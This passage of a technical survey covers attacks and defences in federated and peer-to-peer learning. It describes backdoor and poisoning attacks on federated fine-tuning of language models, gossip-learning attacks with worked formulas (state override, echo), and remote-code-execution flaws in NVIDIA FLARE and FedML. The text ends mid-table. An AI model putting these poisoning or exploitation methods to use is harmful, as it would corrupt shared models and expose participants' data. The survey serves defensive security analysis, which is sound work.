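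Most backdoor studies still assume that a larger share of clients is compromised. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) treats 1 percent as realistic, *BackFed* (2025) uses 10 percent, and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) covers 1 to 10 percent. The main threat in *CARVY-FL* (2026) is still a backdoor with model replacement. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that 10 percent of clients can reliably plant a durable backdoor in an image classifier under standard aggregation, and that the success rate approaches 100 percent with 15 or 25 percent of clients. It concludes that limiting the number of compromised clients is not enough, which applies to a small consortium, but 10 percent of Gboard's clients would be 100 million phones.

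### Poisoning the fine-tuning of language models

Recent work on language models mostly simulates small groups with many attackers. In *FedGraph* (2026), ten clients fine-tune a model with LoRA for ten rounds, and up to four of them poison half their data. Its proposed defence uses a graph to decide how to combine the updates.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) assumes that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious and tests Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The malicious clients train on harmful conversations to make the model less safe in general, without a hidden trigger. The defence trains a classifier to recognise these clients from their LoRA updates. Both papers describe a consortium in which a large minority of members are malicious, which is a much harder case than one malicious member.

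LoRA also gives the attacker a new opening, because a client's two matrices change the model only through their product. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) craft matrices that look normal individually but have a malicious product. They report that standard anomaly detectors missed the attack on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2.

Poisoned data may also come from honest clients. Organisations often fine-tune on text from outside sources, and *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) argues that such untrusted data, spread among honest clients, may be a more practical threat than a few malicious clients. These honest clients would pass an ExclaveFL audit, because they run the right program on the data they committed to. *ProtegoFed* (2026) therefore has clients look for poisoned examples in their own data.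 It notes that one client's data may not be enough to recognise these examples, so clients have to search together.

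## Peer-to-peer training, where every neighbour receives the model

*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) concludes that removing the server tends to make privacy worse. Nobody then collects all the uploads or decides what everyone receives, but every participant gains some of the server's power over its neighbours.

### Gossip averaging on a ring

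In peer-to-peer training, also known as gossip learning, each node trains its model on a batch of its own data, sends the result to its neighbours, and averages their models with its own:

w_v(t+1) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ w_u(t+½)

Here w_u(t+½) is node u's model after its local training step. The sum runs over N(v), which contains node v and its neighbours, and |N(v)| is the number of nodes in that set.

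Suppose four nodes form a ring, A–B–C–D–A, and all start with a single parameter at 0.90.

| Node | After local training | Neighbours | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | B and D | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | A and C | 1.30 |
| C | 1.60 | B and D | 1.10 |
| D | 0.70 | A and C | 1.20 |

The models now differ by at most 0.30, down from 0.90. If training stopped and averaging continued, all four would approach 1.15, the overall mean. Pasquini and colleagues call this agreement *consensus*.

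With a server, A would receive only the 1.15 and could work out only the sum of the other three updates, +0.60. On the ring, A receives B's 1.00 and D's 0.70 separately. Since everyone started at 0.90, A can work out that B's update was +0.10 and D's was −0.20.

### Subtracting the neighbours' neighbours

In the second round, the nodes start from different models. Suppose B trains from 1.30 to 1.35 and sends the result. To calculate B's update, A needs B's starting value of 1.30. That value depends partly on C's earlier model, which A never received.

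If A also has a link to C, it holds all three models that B averaged. It computes (1.30 + 1.00 + 1.60)/3 = 1.30 and obtains B's update, +0.05. An attacker can do this to any neighbour whose other neighbours are all linked to the attacker too.

The attacker doesn't need to know who those neighbours are. One training step changes a model only slightly, so the attacker can try different groups of nodes and keep the one whose average is closest to the victim's next model. In the example, the average of A, B and C differs from that model by 0.05, and adding D would increase the difference to 0.20. With millions of parameters, a wrong group is very unlikely to fit by chance. Two consecutive rounds are enough, so changing neighbours during training does not rule out the attack.

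Near consensus, the attacker needs even less, because its own model is almost the same as the victim's starting model.

Once the attacker has isolated the update, they can try gradient inversion just as a server would. Pasquini and colleagues show images reconstructed this way from a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 photographs, but we can't tell from these examples what share of a batch an attacker would recover. In their experiments, each node also takes one local step per round, which makes inversion easier.

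### Why a neighbour's model reveals more than a global one

A neighbour's model can leak information even if the attacker cannot isolate the update, because until the models reach consensus, each one mainly reflects the data of its owner and nearby nodes. In a chain of five nodes, repeated averaging reduces the weight of the fifth node's update to 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/54, by the time it reaches the first node, whereas a server would give each of the five updates a weight of 1/5.

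Pasquini and colleagues measured the effect with membership inference, using a simple test on the model's outputs. They trained ResNet-20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, another set of photographs, and gave each node an equal random share of the data. The graphs included:

- a *torus*, a grid whose edges wrap around, with 36 nodes and four neighbours each;
- random graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours;
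- a social network of 32 people with 5.74 neighbours on average.

The federated baseline used FedAvg with the same number of users, each training on one batch in every round. This is equivalent to gossip averaging on a graph where every user is connected to every other user. Because the two systems learn at different speeds, the researchers compared models with the same gap between training and test accuracy.

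Neighbours' models leaked more about membership than the federated global model did. The difference appeared even when the system as a whole barely overfitted, but it vanished as the nodes reached consensus. The paper plots average accuracy over 16 runs, so the results do not show how many records an attacker could identify at a low false-positive rate.

Leakage fell as the number of neighbours rose from 3 to 24 on 36-node random graphs, but it increased on larger tori, where each node still had only four neighbours. Taking two or three local steps per round also increased leakage, so the extra local training that hinders gradient inversion makes membership inference easier.

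An attacker with several neighbours can sharpen the membership test by exaggerating what is distinctive about the victim's model:

w_v + (m − 1) × (w_v − w_others)

m counts the attacker and its neighbours, and w_others is the average of their models without the victim's. On a torus, m is 5, so if the victim's parameter is 1.30 and the others average 1.10, the exaggerated value is 1.30 + 4 × 0.20 = 2.10. The exaggeration works best when the models are already fairly similar, because their average then closely reflects what they share. Earlier in training, the unmodified model is the better target. The attacker can choose between the two models by checking how far apart its neighbours' models are.

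### Taking control of a neighbour

A malicious node also has more influence than a malicious client. On the 36-node torus, it supplies a fifth of each neighbour's average, whereas a client supplies 1/36 of the global average when a server combines the models. The node can also send a different model to each neighbour.

If the attacker knows every other model that its victim will average, it can cancel them and choose the result. This is the *state-override attack*:

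w_A = |N(v)| × w_target − Σ w_u

The sum includes the victim and all its neighbours except the attacker. Suppose A is linked to B and C and wants B's parameter to become 2.00. B's own model is at 1.00 and C's is at 1.60, so A sends 3 × 2.00 − 2.60 = 3.40. B averages 3.40, 1.00 and 1.60 and gets 2.00. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model replacement uses similar scaling, but their attacker has to assume that the honest updates nearly cancel, while the attacker here can read them.

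The attacker has to send its model last to achieve this precision. If everyone must send at the same time, the attacker can use the models from the previous round instead. In a test on a small network, this still gave the attacker at least 98.7 percent control of the victim's parameters.

The attacker can use this control to plant a backdoor or to install parameters designed for gradient inversion. Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated gradient inversion on batches of 64 STL10 images. Their attack took two gossip rounds, one to install the parameters and one to collect the victim's response, while a malicious server would need one round.

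A simpler *echo attack* needs neither training data nor knowledge of the victim's other neighbours. The attacker keeps sending the victim an exaggerated version of the victim's own model, so the victim overfits to its own data. The attacker's other neighbours receive the same model and pass on some of its influence, which increases the overfitting. On average, the victim overfitted about ten times as much as other nodes, and membership inference remained effective after the system reached consensus. Victims with few neighbours were the most vulnerable.

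### Denser graphs, noise and secure aggregation

Adding links makes the models more alike and reduces each node's influence, but it also lets more nodes see all the models that a victim averages. In a fully connected network of 36 nodes, each node sends 35 copies of its model per round instead of four. Every node can then isolate the others' updates, which only the server could do in a federated system.

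Secure aggregation would let a node learn the sum of its neighbours' models but not the individual ones. On a fully connected graph, a node would then have about as much protection against an honest-but-curious node as a federated client has against another client. The overhead is much higher, however, because every node has to act as a server for all the others.

An attacker with two nodes may still get around this protection. Suppose one node receives a sum of 4.90 that includes the victim's model, and the other receives a sum of 3.60 from the same group without the victim. The difference, 1.30, is the victim's model. This works even if trusted hardware computes both sums correctly, as long as both groups meet the protocol's minimum size. On a fully connected graph, the second node can get the sum without the victim by pretending that the victim dropped out.

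Differential privacy does not depend on the graph if each node adds enough noise to protect its own model before sending it. This noise lowers accuracy, and splitting the noise among nodes through secure aggregation recovers less of that accuracy when each node has few neighbours.

Nodes can also limit how far each neighbour can move their models. In the override example, a limit of 0.60 would let A's message move B to 1.40 instead of 2.00. But the limit also reduces what B learns from honest neighbours with unusual models, so B's model retains more information about B's own data. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, this kind of clipping tended to strengthen the echo attack.

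Several of the strongest attacks depend on the attacker choosing its neighbours freely. Hospitals that know each other could fix the graph and reject new links, but they would still have to trust their neighbours. In an open network, a coordinator would have to enforce the graph, and a malicious one could make itself everyone's neighbour.

Whether gossip is worse than a server also depends on whom the participants distrust. A federated server receives every upload, while each node on a large, fixed ring receives models from at most two neighbours. People who trust their neighbours more than any available server operator might reasonably choose the ring. Pasquini and colleagues' conclusion is strongest for open networks, where one attacker can connect to many victims.

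Their comparison also covers plain model averaging. Other algorithms exchange different information, and *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) claims a privacy advantage for one family of them. *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (2024) proposes to protect the nodes without adding noise. *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) studies how leakage depends on *graph mixing*, the spread of information through the network.

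### Whole models and slices in internet-scale training

Groups that train large language models over the internet often use public text, so they may have little training data to hide. They may instead want to keep the finished weights from any one participant, who could use them to sell access to the model. Ordinary gossip and federated training cannot prevent this. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) notes that data-parallel training, in which nodes process different data with copies of the same model, requires every node to store the whole model.

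The alternative is to give each participant only a slice of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in which the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens of web text. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and used 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards.

Pluralis divided the model's 32 transformer blocks into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held one of the five middle stages, which had four blocks each. Separate machines called *trainers* held no parameters and passed the intermediate results from one stage to the next.

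Pluralis had access to every stage of the model. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but this holds only for individual machines. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, kept four nodes in each of the others, and saved the checkpoints. It also trained the whole model on its own machines for the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps. The paper acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

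Machines holding the same stage kept their copies similar by averaging 5 percent of the parameters every 20 steps. Contributors sent these values only to Pluralis's nodes, which returned the average. Unlike gossip neighbours, contributors therefore did not receive each other's individual models, but Pluralis's nodes had the same access as a federated server.

A contributor might also collect several stages by leaving and rejoining. Pluralis admitted 208 clients, counted by internet address, and 106 of them returned at least once. An admission service assigned newcomers to whichever stage needed more capacity. A contributor who eventually received all five middle stages would have 20 of the 32 blocks, but not the first or last stage.

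### Making slices from different times incompatible

Pluralis Research uses the term *Protocol Models* for networks that people can train together but no participant can extract. Its *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* presents this protection against extraction as the basis for sharing ownership and revenue among contributors. Splitting the model does not by itself prevent extraction, because an attacker can collect the slices one at a time. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compresses the traffic between stages by up to 99 percent, which makes split training practical over home connections but does not hide the weights.

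*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the slices regularly so that slices from different times do not fit together. Suppose one slice multiplies its input by 2 and the next by 3, for a total of 6. The protocol multiplies the first slice's weight by a random number, say 5, and divides the second's by the same number. The weights become 10 and 0.6, and the total is still 6. An attacker who combines the old first slice with the new second one gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 instead of 6.

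In a real model, the random number is an invertible matrix T. If V is the last weight matrix of one stage and U is the first of the next, the change is

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

The two matrices cancel when data pass through both current stages. The nodes then delete T and later repeat the process with a new one. An attacker who misses several changes needs the product of all the missing matrices. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, each matrix has about four million entries. Participants see the latest T, so a waiting period stops them from leaving one stage and joining another before the next change.

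Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to the weights of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with almost no effect on the models' predictions. Changing the weights every 30 seconds would slow the trained Llama model by about 3 percent and use 10 percent more graphics memory. In training tests on three sizes of GPT-2, rotation matrices left the learning curves essentially unchanged.

In another test, the attacker had collected every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but at different times, so the layers were incompatible. The combined model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a fixed level of performance took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train from scratch, so the stolen weights saved at most 40 percent. A better method of aligning them might save more.

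One such method uses the intermediate values that participants see. If the same text passes through the model before and after the missing changes, the attacker can compare the values and solve for the combined matrix. Long and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to get matching inputs and that the protocol can easily prevent them.

But an attacker may not need matching inputs. A rotation changes the directions in which the values vary without changing how much they vary. An attacker might recover much of the rotation by comparing these directions across many ordinary texts from both periods. The main experiments test retraining, not this kind of statistical alignment.

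The scheme also assumes that no attacker controls a node in every stage at once, because slices from the same moment still fit together. It would not have prevented Pluralis from assembling Pluralis-8B. All tests of the scheme ran on a single machine, without real network conditions or attacks that exploit timing. The published settings for Pluralis-8B do not list the scheme's changing matrices, and the run used the AdamW optimiser, whereas the training tests used Muon. The public run therefore shows that people can train a split model over the internet, but it does not show that the model cannot be extracted.

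If the scheme worked, it would also make the model harder to audit. Long and colleagues acknowledge that it would prevent people from inspecting or disabling the weights. A participant could still send manipulated parameters for its own stage, but an outside auditor would have no complete copy to search for a backdoor and could only test the model's answers.

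## Messages that run code on the receiver: the NVIDIA FLARE flaws

Poisoned updates and crafted models work through the numbers in a message, but a message can also exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. In the worst case, a client can send one specially made message that runs a program of the client's choice on the server before the server examines any parameters.

NVIDIA FLARE, a widely used open-source toolkit for federated learning, has had two flaws of this kind. One, from 2022, came from its use of *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. The other, which NVIDIA disclosed in April 2026, was in the format FLARE now uses instead of pickle.

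### How a receiver rebuilds an object

A running program keeps an update as an *object*, a structure in memory with a type and several fields. A network carries only bytes, so the sender converts the object into bytes (*serialisation*) and the receiver rebuilds the object from them (*deserialisation*). An update of +0.30 from 600 records might travel as:

type: Update, change: 0.30, records: 600

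The type is riskier than the numbers, which may be false but don't make the receiver run any code. To build an Update, the receiver has to find and run the code that defines this type, so a sender who can name any type has some control over which code runs.

Pickle gives the sender far more control. A pickled object is a series of instructions for rebuilding the original, and these can make Python load a named function and call it with given values. This lets programmers save almost any object with no extra work. But Python follows the instructions as it reads them, so any harmful code has already run by the time the receiver can inspect the finished object. The *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists this type of flaw as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data".

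A program that reads only its own pickle files runs little risk. In federated learning, however, the bytes come from another organisation.

### From pickle to FOBS

FLARE versions before 2.1.4 used pickle in a way that let an unprivileged attacker on the network run code. OSV's *CVE-2022-34668* (2022) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

FLARE's server and clients now use FOBS, the Flare Object Serializer, to exchange messages. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* describes it as a replacement for pickle "for security purposes". FOBS builds on MessagePack, a format for simple values such as numbers, text, lists and dictionaries. For any other type, it needs a *decomposer*, which is code that breaks an object into simple values and puts it back together. A decomposer for the example update would turn it into the list (0.30, 600), and the same decomposer on the server would rebuild the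 update.

Writing a decomposer for every type is tedious, so FOBS also includes generic ones. One handles *dataclasses*, types that mainly hold fields. It works for many types, so the message has to name the type to build. Before version 2.7.2, FLARE loaded the named type without checking whether a message should contain it. As a result, authenticated participants could run any Python code on the aggregation server, according to NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.2*.

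MessagePack by itself carries only data. FOBS added type names to it, which brought back some of the risk that had made pickle unsuitable.

### Why low privileges are no obstacle to an insider

MITRE (2026), which maintains the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, published the FOBS flaw on 28 April as CVE-2026-24186, with a severity of 8.8. The score combines ratings for how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do. Both the FOBS flaw and the pickle flaw let an attacker work over the network, with little difficulty and no help from a user, and gain full control over the data and the service. The FOBS flaw scores lower than the pickle flaw's 9.8 because it requires low privileges rather than none, which is the only rating that differs.

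The requirement is a real barrier to outsiders because FLARE's server and clients identify each other with certificates by default, as NVIDIA's *Communication Security* explains. Each participant receives a "startup kit" that contains its certificate and private key. A hospital in the consortium therefore already meets the requirement, as does anyone who steals a kit from the hospital with the weakest security. A consortium that wants protection from its own members should treat the FOBS flaw as if it scored 9.8.

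FLARE also runs other people's code by design, because authorised users can submit training jobs to the participating sites. But each site can decide who may submit jobs and which jobs may run. Code that enters through the FOBS flaw bypasses these checks, so the sender does not need permission to submit jobs.

### The flaws disclosed on the same day

NVIDIA disclosed two other flaws with the FOBS one and fixed all three in version 2.7.2.

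| Flaw | Part of FLARE | Severity | Login needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2022-34668 | Pickle messages | 9.8 | No | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24186 | FOBS messages | 8.8 | Yes | Code execution |
| CVE-2026-24178 | Dashboard | 9.8 | No | Higher privileges, code execution |
| CVE-2026-24204 | File access | 6.5 | Yes | Disclosure of information |

The Dashboard is a web interface that a project's administrator uses to invite organisations to join. MITRE (2026) classifies its flaw as an authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key, which means a user can reach someone else's record by changing an identifier in a request, because the software does not check who owns the record. The Dashboard is also one of two ways to create startup kits, so an outsider who took it over might obtain a kit and then use the FOBS flaw while appearing to be an insider.

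Tenable's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) describes the third flaw as *path traversal*, in which an attacker requests a file using a path that leads outside the folder the software is supposed to serve. NVIDIA's release notes describe a path traversal fix in FileRetriever, a FLARE component that sends requested files, probably for the same flaw. An attacker could read files but not change them.

On 29 April, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the FOBS or Dashboard flaws, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24204* (2026) shows the same assessment for the path traversal. In May, Cybersecurity Help's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) listed no public exploit for the FOBS flaw. So no attack is known, although a consortium might not notice a member misusing the flaws, or might prefer not to announce it.

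### The same weakness in vantage6 and FedML

Another federated learning system, vantage6, had the same problem with pickle. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-23930 Detail* (2023), it used pickle by default before version 4.0.0, which affected anyone who posted tasks with the default setting. Users could avoid the problem without upgrading by choosing JSON, a text format that holds only simple values.

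FedML, a library for federated and distributed training, had essentially the same flaw in 2026 that NVIDIA had fixed in 2022. *FedML-AI FedML <= 0.8.9 Remote Code Execution* (Ana10gy, 2026) reports that the software passed network messages straight to pickle without requiring the sender to log in. GCVE (2026) published the flaw on 5 April as CVE-2026-5536, listing versions up to 0.8.9 as affected, and notes that the vendor did not respond to an early warning.

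INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) nevertheless lists a severity of only 6.9 or 7.3, depending on the version of the scoring system. The 6.9 score is based on the assumption that an attacker could do only limited damage. If Ana10gy is right that an attacker can run any code, that assumption is hard to defend, and an operator who ranks repairs by score would fix this flaw too late. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting fedml package* (2026) listed no fixed version. As of 29 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026) classed the flaw as not known to be exploited.

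### What an attacker gains on the server

NVIDIA's *Security FAQ* explains that in a FedAvg job, FLARE's server combines the updates and saves the final model to storage it can access. The server normally holds all the clients' updates in memory at once during aggregation. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* describes a new option that saves memory by writing each update to a temporary file. Code that runs with the server's permissions could read the updates from memory or from these files.

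A hospital entitled only to the broadcasts could therefore read every other hospital's upload and try to reconstruct training records from it. It could also send each client a different model, or replace the global model directly instead of scaling up its own update and hoping the other updates cancel out. If it copied the server's private key, it might be able to impersonate the server until the operator replaced the key, even if the operator had already installed the fix.

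The attack might then spread to the clients, because they use FOBS to read the server's messages. MITRE's description of the flaw covers any malicious FOBS message, not just those sent to a server. On a client's machine, the attacker's code could read any file the client program can, including the training data that FLARE itself never sends.

In a system with a central aggregator, an attacker who controls the server controls the model that every site trains on, even if each site's own policies remain in force. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it claims that, because each site controls its own security, "no single point of compromise can affect the entire system".

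### Why secure aggregation, noise and robust averaging do not help

These protections all work on the numbers in an update, which the server can use only after rebuilding the update from the client's message. A malicious client could send a message that runs code on the server during that rebuilding. If the server rejects any update longer than 0.2, the client could send an update of length 0.1, or no update at all, and its code would still run because the server checks the length only after reading the message.

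Medians and trimmed means have the same problem, because an attacker on the server can ignore the aggregate and write its own model.

With secure aggregation, clients mask the numbers in their updates, but the server still has to parse the messages that carry them. If an attacker breaks into the server, secure aggregation still hides honest clients' individual updates, but only as well as it would from a malicious server.

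Likewise, noise that the clients add before uploading still limits what the attacker can learn from the uploads, but noise that the server adds does not.

Running the server in a trusted execution environment does not fix the flaw either. Attestation would correctly show that the server was running, say, FLARE 2.7.1, but the attacker's code would still run inside the protected memory alongside the updates. For attestation to protect the updates, the clients would also have to know that version 2.7.1 was unsafe and refuse to send it anything.

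### Formats that hold only data

The most direct defence is a format that cannot specify a function or type. An update is mostly a list of arrays, so it needs little more than their names, shapes and values. The *safetensors* file format for model parameters stores only these. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* reports that FLARE replaced an unsafe way of loading PyTorch models with one based on safetensors. Version 2.7.2 also uses safetensors to send PyTorch parameters between server and clients.

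The receiver's own program determines what to build from the data. In the example, it would expect one change and one record count and put them into an Update, whatever else the message contained. This works well for parameters, but FLARE also sends settings and other structured objects, which still go through FOBS.

For those, the receiver needs a strict list of permitted types. NVIDIA's *Decomposer for Large Objects* describes two checks that FOBS now makes. FOBS accepts a decomposer only if it comes with FLARE or the receiver's program has registered it. FOBS also lets a generic decomposer build a type that the program has not registered only if the type's name is on a list. The list starts with FLARE's own types, and developers can add others.

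Every type added to the list gives senders more code they can make the receiver run. NVIDIA tells developers that a dataclass should only store its values when Python creates it, not open files or network connections. The list cannot check this, so whoever adds a type has to read its code.

FLARE's history is a reason not to rely on the list alone. Version 2.7.0 had already replaced automatic type registration with a fixed list to prevent unsafe deserialisation, but it still contained the flaw that was fixed in 2.7.2.

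### Isolating the parser and limiting its permissions

Even code that reads a data-only format can contain bugs, for example in how it handles a message that misstates an array's length. An operator can limit the damage by rebuilding each message in a separate process without access to the network, keys or other clients' updates. This process returns only an array of the expected shape to the main server, which must read it as plain numbers and not as another object.

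With ten hospitals, the server could start ten such processes, one per message, and shut them down afterwards. A malicious hospital that took over its process could return false numbers, but it could have put false numbers in its upload anyway. The isolation would reduce code execution to ordinary model poisoning, which the server can at least restrain by limiting the length of updates.

FLARE 2.8.0 can run each job in its own container or, on a cluster, in its own *pod*, a group of isolated containers. Each job can then access only the datasets configured for its study, which could keep an attacker in one study away from another study's data. This isolation does not separate members of the same study, because the job that reads a malicious update also has to combine it with everyone else's updates.

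The server program should also have as few permissions as possible. It does not need to read the files of unrelated projects, create new participants or connect to arbitrary addresses. In FLARE's older process, a project administrator generates the private keys for everyone. FLARE 2.8.0 lets each participant create its own key and keep it locally. If participants do this, an attacker who breaks into the administrator's machine cannot steal their keys from it.

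### Getting the fix installed

Version 2.7.2 fixes all three flaws from April 2026, but operators need to know to install it. The release notes at first described the FOBS fix only as "Improved error handling in FOBS serialization". On 15 March, FLARE developer chesterxgchen (2026) proposed a fuller description in *Update 2.7.2 release notes with CWE IDs for security fixes*, because security scanners could not otherwise recognise the fix. NVIDIA's notes now include that description.

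The proposal publicly explained the flaw more than six weeks before the CVE entry appeared. During that time, an attacker following the project's development could have learned about the flaw, while an operator relying on a scanner would have had no warning. Members of a consortium should therefore agree in advance who watches for new releases and how quickly everyone installs them. They need to update the clients as well as the server, since both read FOBS messages.

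## Google's protected aggregation service and what it leaves exposed

Many of the attacks described so far need a server operator who can read individual uploads or run any program on them. Google has built a service meant to prevent both. Phones encrypt their data before uploading it, and the decryption keys exist only inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), where even Google's staff should not be able to read them.

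Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Confidential Federated Computations*. They consider several people who could each misuse the server. An analyst might write a query that singles somebody out, a programmer might publish code that leaks data, an operator might run the same analysis many times, and the owner of the data centre controls the machines.

### One upload, step by step

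The design depends on a program called the *ledger*, which runs in a TEE and keeps the private keys in its protected memory. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the values 12, 7 and 20, and an analyst wants the total.

1. Each phone downloads the query, an *access policy*, and the ledger's attestation with a public key. The policy lists which programs may process the data, in what order, with what settings and how many times. For example, it might allow one program to select some columns and another to compute a noisy sum with ε of at most 1, once each.
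2. The phone checks the attestation, in which AMD's hardware vouches for hashes of the firmware, the operating system and the ledger program. It also checks that the policy is one it accepts.
3. Phone C encrypts its 20 with a fresh key and encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. This second encryption is tied to the policy, so nobody can recover the key after altering the policy.
4. Google's ordinary servers store the encrypted values. They can delay, copy or delete them but not read them.
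5. A processing program starts in another TEE and asks the ledger for the keys. The ledger checks the program's attestation and settings against the policy, records the use, and releases the keys only if the policy still allows it.
6. The program decrypts the values, clips them if necessary, adds them up and adds noise. It releases, say, 43 instead of 39. Any intermediate result leaves the TEE encrypted.
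7. When a key pair expires, the ledger deletes the private key, which makes every stored copy of the data unreadable.

The limit on the number of uses prevents an operator from running the analysis 100 times with fresh noise and averaging the results, which would reduce the noise to a tenth. Reusing the same noise would not protect C, because the operator could run the analysis with and without C and subtract the results. If the noise is +4 both times, the operator gets 43 with C and 23 without, and the difference of 20 is C's value. The ledger keeps its record of uses in the same memory as the private keys, so an operator who restarts it to erase the record also loses the keys.

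The design also withstands fake phones. If A and B are fake, the operator can subtract their values, but C's 20 still carries the full noise because the TEE adds the noise itself and doesn't rely on other phones to add a share.

| Protection | Whom it restrains | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tied to the data | An analyst or operator who wants to use the data for something else | Phones that reject weak policies |
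| Attestation | An operator who substitutes another program | AMD's hardware and signing keys |
| Key release with a use limit | An operator who repeats an analysis | Correct ledger code and a record that nobody can reset |
| Clipping, summing and noise in a TEE | Curious staff, and an operator with fake phones | Correct processing code and noise that stays secret |
| Public log | A programmer who publishes leaky code | Outsiders who read the code |

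Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware works as promised or the rest of the platform is uncompromised, so an attacker would need both a weakness in the TEE and an insider to exploit it. The argument assumes that the attested code has no flaws like those in NVIDIA FLARE.

### What the public log can prove

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is harmless. Google therefore publishes the source code with build instructions, so anyone can compile it and compare the hash. In the 2024 design, phones accepted programs whose hashes were on a fixed list. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) report that phones now also require proof that the ledger and the policy appear in Rekor, a public log designed to reveal any tampering with past entries.

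Google could still publish a program that leaks data, but the log prevents it from doing so secretly. The log's value depends on outsiders examining the entries and understanding the code, which may include a whole Linux system.

Phone owners also have to trust the software on the phone. Google writes Gboard, which has to check the attestation before it uploads anything. Eichner and colleagues publish the code for these checks but acknowledge that the apps containing it may be proprietary or impossible for outsiders to rebuild exactly. Security researchers can inspect the attestation records that their own phones produce, but an ordinary user has to trust that the installed app makes the checks and sends nothing by another route.

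The deletion date is a weaker guarantee than the limit on uses, because a TEE has no trustworthy clock. Phones do not upload data if the ledger's time is clearly wrong, but the operator could slow the clock after the upload and delay the keys' deletion.

### Counting words and classifying recordings

Google first described a production use in March 2025, for finding words missing from Gboard's dictionary. Phones upload words that their owners typed, and a program in a TEE counts them, adds noise to the counts, and drops every word whose noisy count is below a threshold. Without the threshold, a surname that only one person typed could appear in the list, which would reveal that someone had typed it. If the surname's count is 1, the noise is +3 and the threshold is 50, its noisy count is 4, so the program drops it.

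In the previous system, each phone added its own noise, which gave only ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new system achieves ε = ln 3 per week, which lowers the factor e^ε from about 22,000 for one day to 3 for a week. Van Overveldt and Ramage also report that the new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, whereas the old one took weeks and often failed in languages with few users.

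*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a second use. Google wanted to know what people record with Recorder, the voice-recording app on its Pixel phones. If a phone's owner has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone uploads some encrypted transcripts. Inside a TEE, the language model Gemma 3 4B sorts them into topics such as reminders or business meetings, and Google receives only noisy totals. The published example used ε = 1 per user.

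By then, a *key management service* released the keys. Google's code repository, *confidential federated compute*, lists this service among the programs that run in TEEs.

The analyst can give the model any instructions, even ones designed to single out one person, because the noise limits what the totals reveal. This protection requires the program to process each user's data separately and keep nothing from one user to the next. Otherwise, the model could repeat one person's answer in place of a thousand other people's, and the total would reveal that answer despite the noise.

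Recorder uploads whole transcripts, which contain far more information than word counts. If the protection failed, an attacker would have the transcripts without needing gradient inversion.

### Does Google train models this way?

Both uses are analytics, in which phones upload data and Google gets a table of totals. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues also presented the Recorder system as analytics in their June 2026 talk, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*. Training is harder to protect because it takes many rounds, and each round depends on the model from the previous one.

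Eichner and colleagues describe two ways to train models using trusted execution environments (TEEs). In the first, phones still compute updates and a TEE replaces the ordinary server, but the phones receive every intermediate model. In the second, phones upload encrypted training examples, and TEEs do all the training and release only the finished model. The second design also allows models that are too large for a phone.

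In March 2025, Van Overveldt and Ramage expected Gboard's model training to move to the new technique soon. It has since moved, and in the production system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues reported in 2026, phones upload training examples instead of model updates.

Training inside TEEs also limits what a malicious client can do. A phone that uploads examples cannot multiply its update by a hundred, because the TEE computes the update, but the phone can still upload mislabelled examples.

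### Adding up values that stay encrypted

In the systems described so far, a TEE decrypts each phone's data, so anyone who breaks into the TEE can read it. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) adds a second layer of protection. The server adds up the phones' values while they are still encrypted, so its memory never holds one phone's value in readable form, even inside the TEE. Each contributing phone sends one message, whereas older secure aggregation based on masks needed phones to stay online for several exchanges.

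The protocol uses encryption in which adding the encrypted values also adds the keys. Suppose numbers wrap around at 100 and everyone knows the multiplier 7. To encrypt its value, each phone picks a secret one-time key and adds 7 times that key to the value.

| Phone | Value | Secret key | Encrypted value |
|---|---|---|---|
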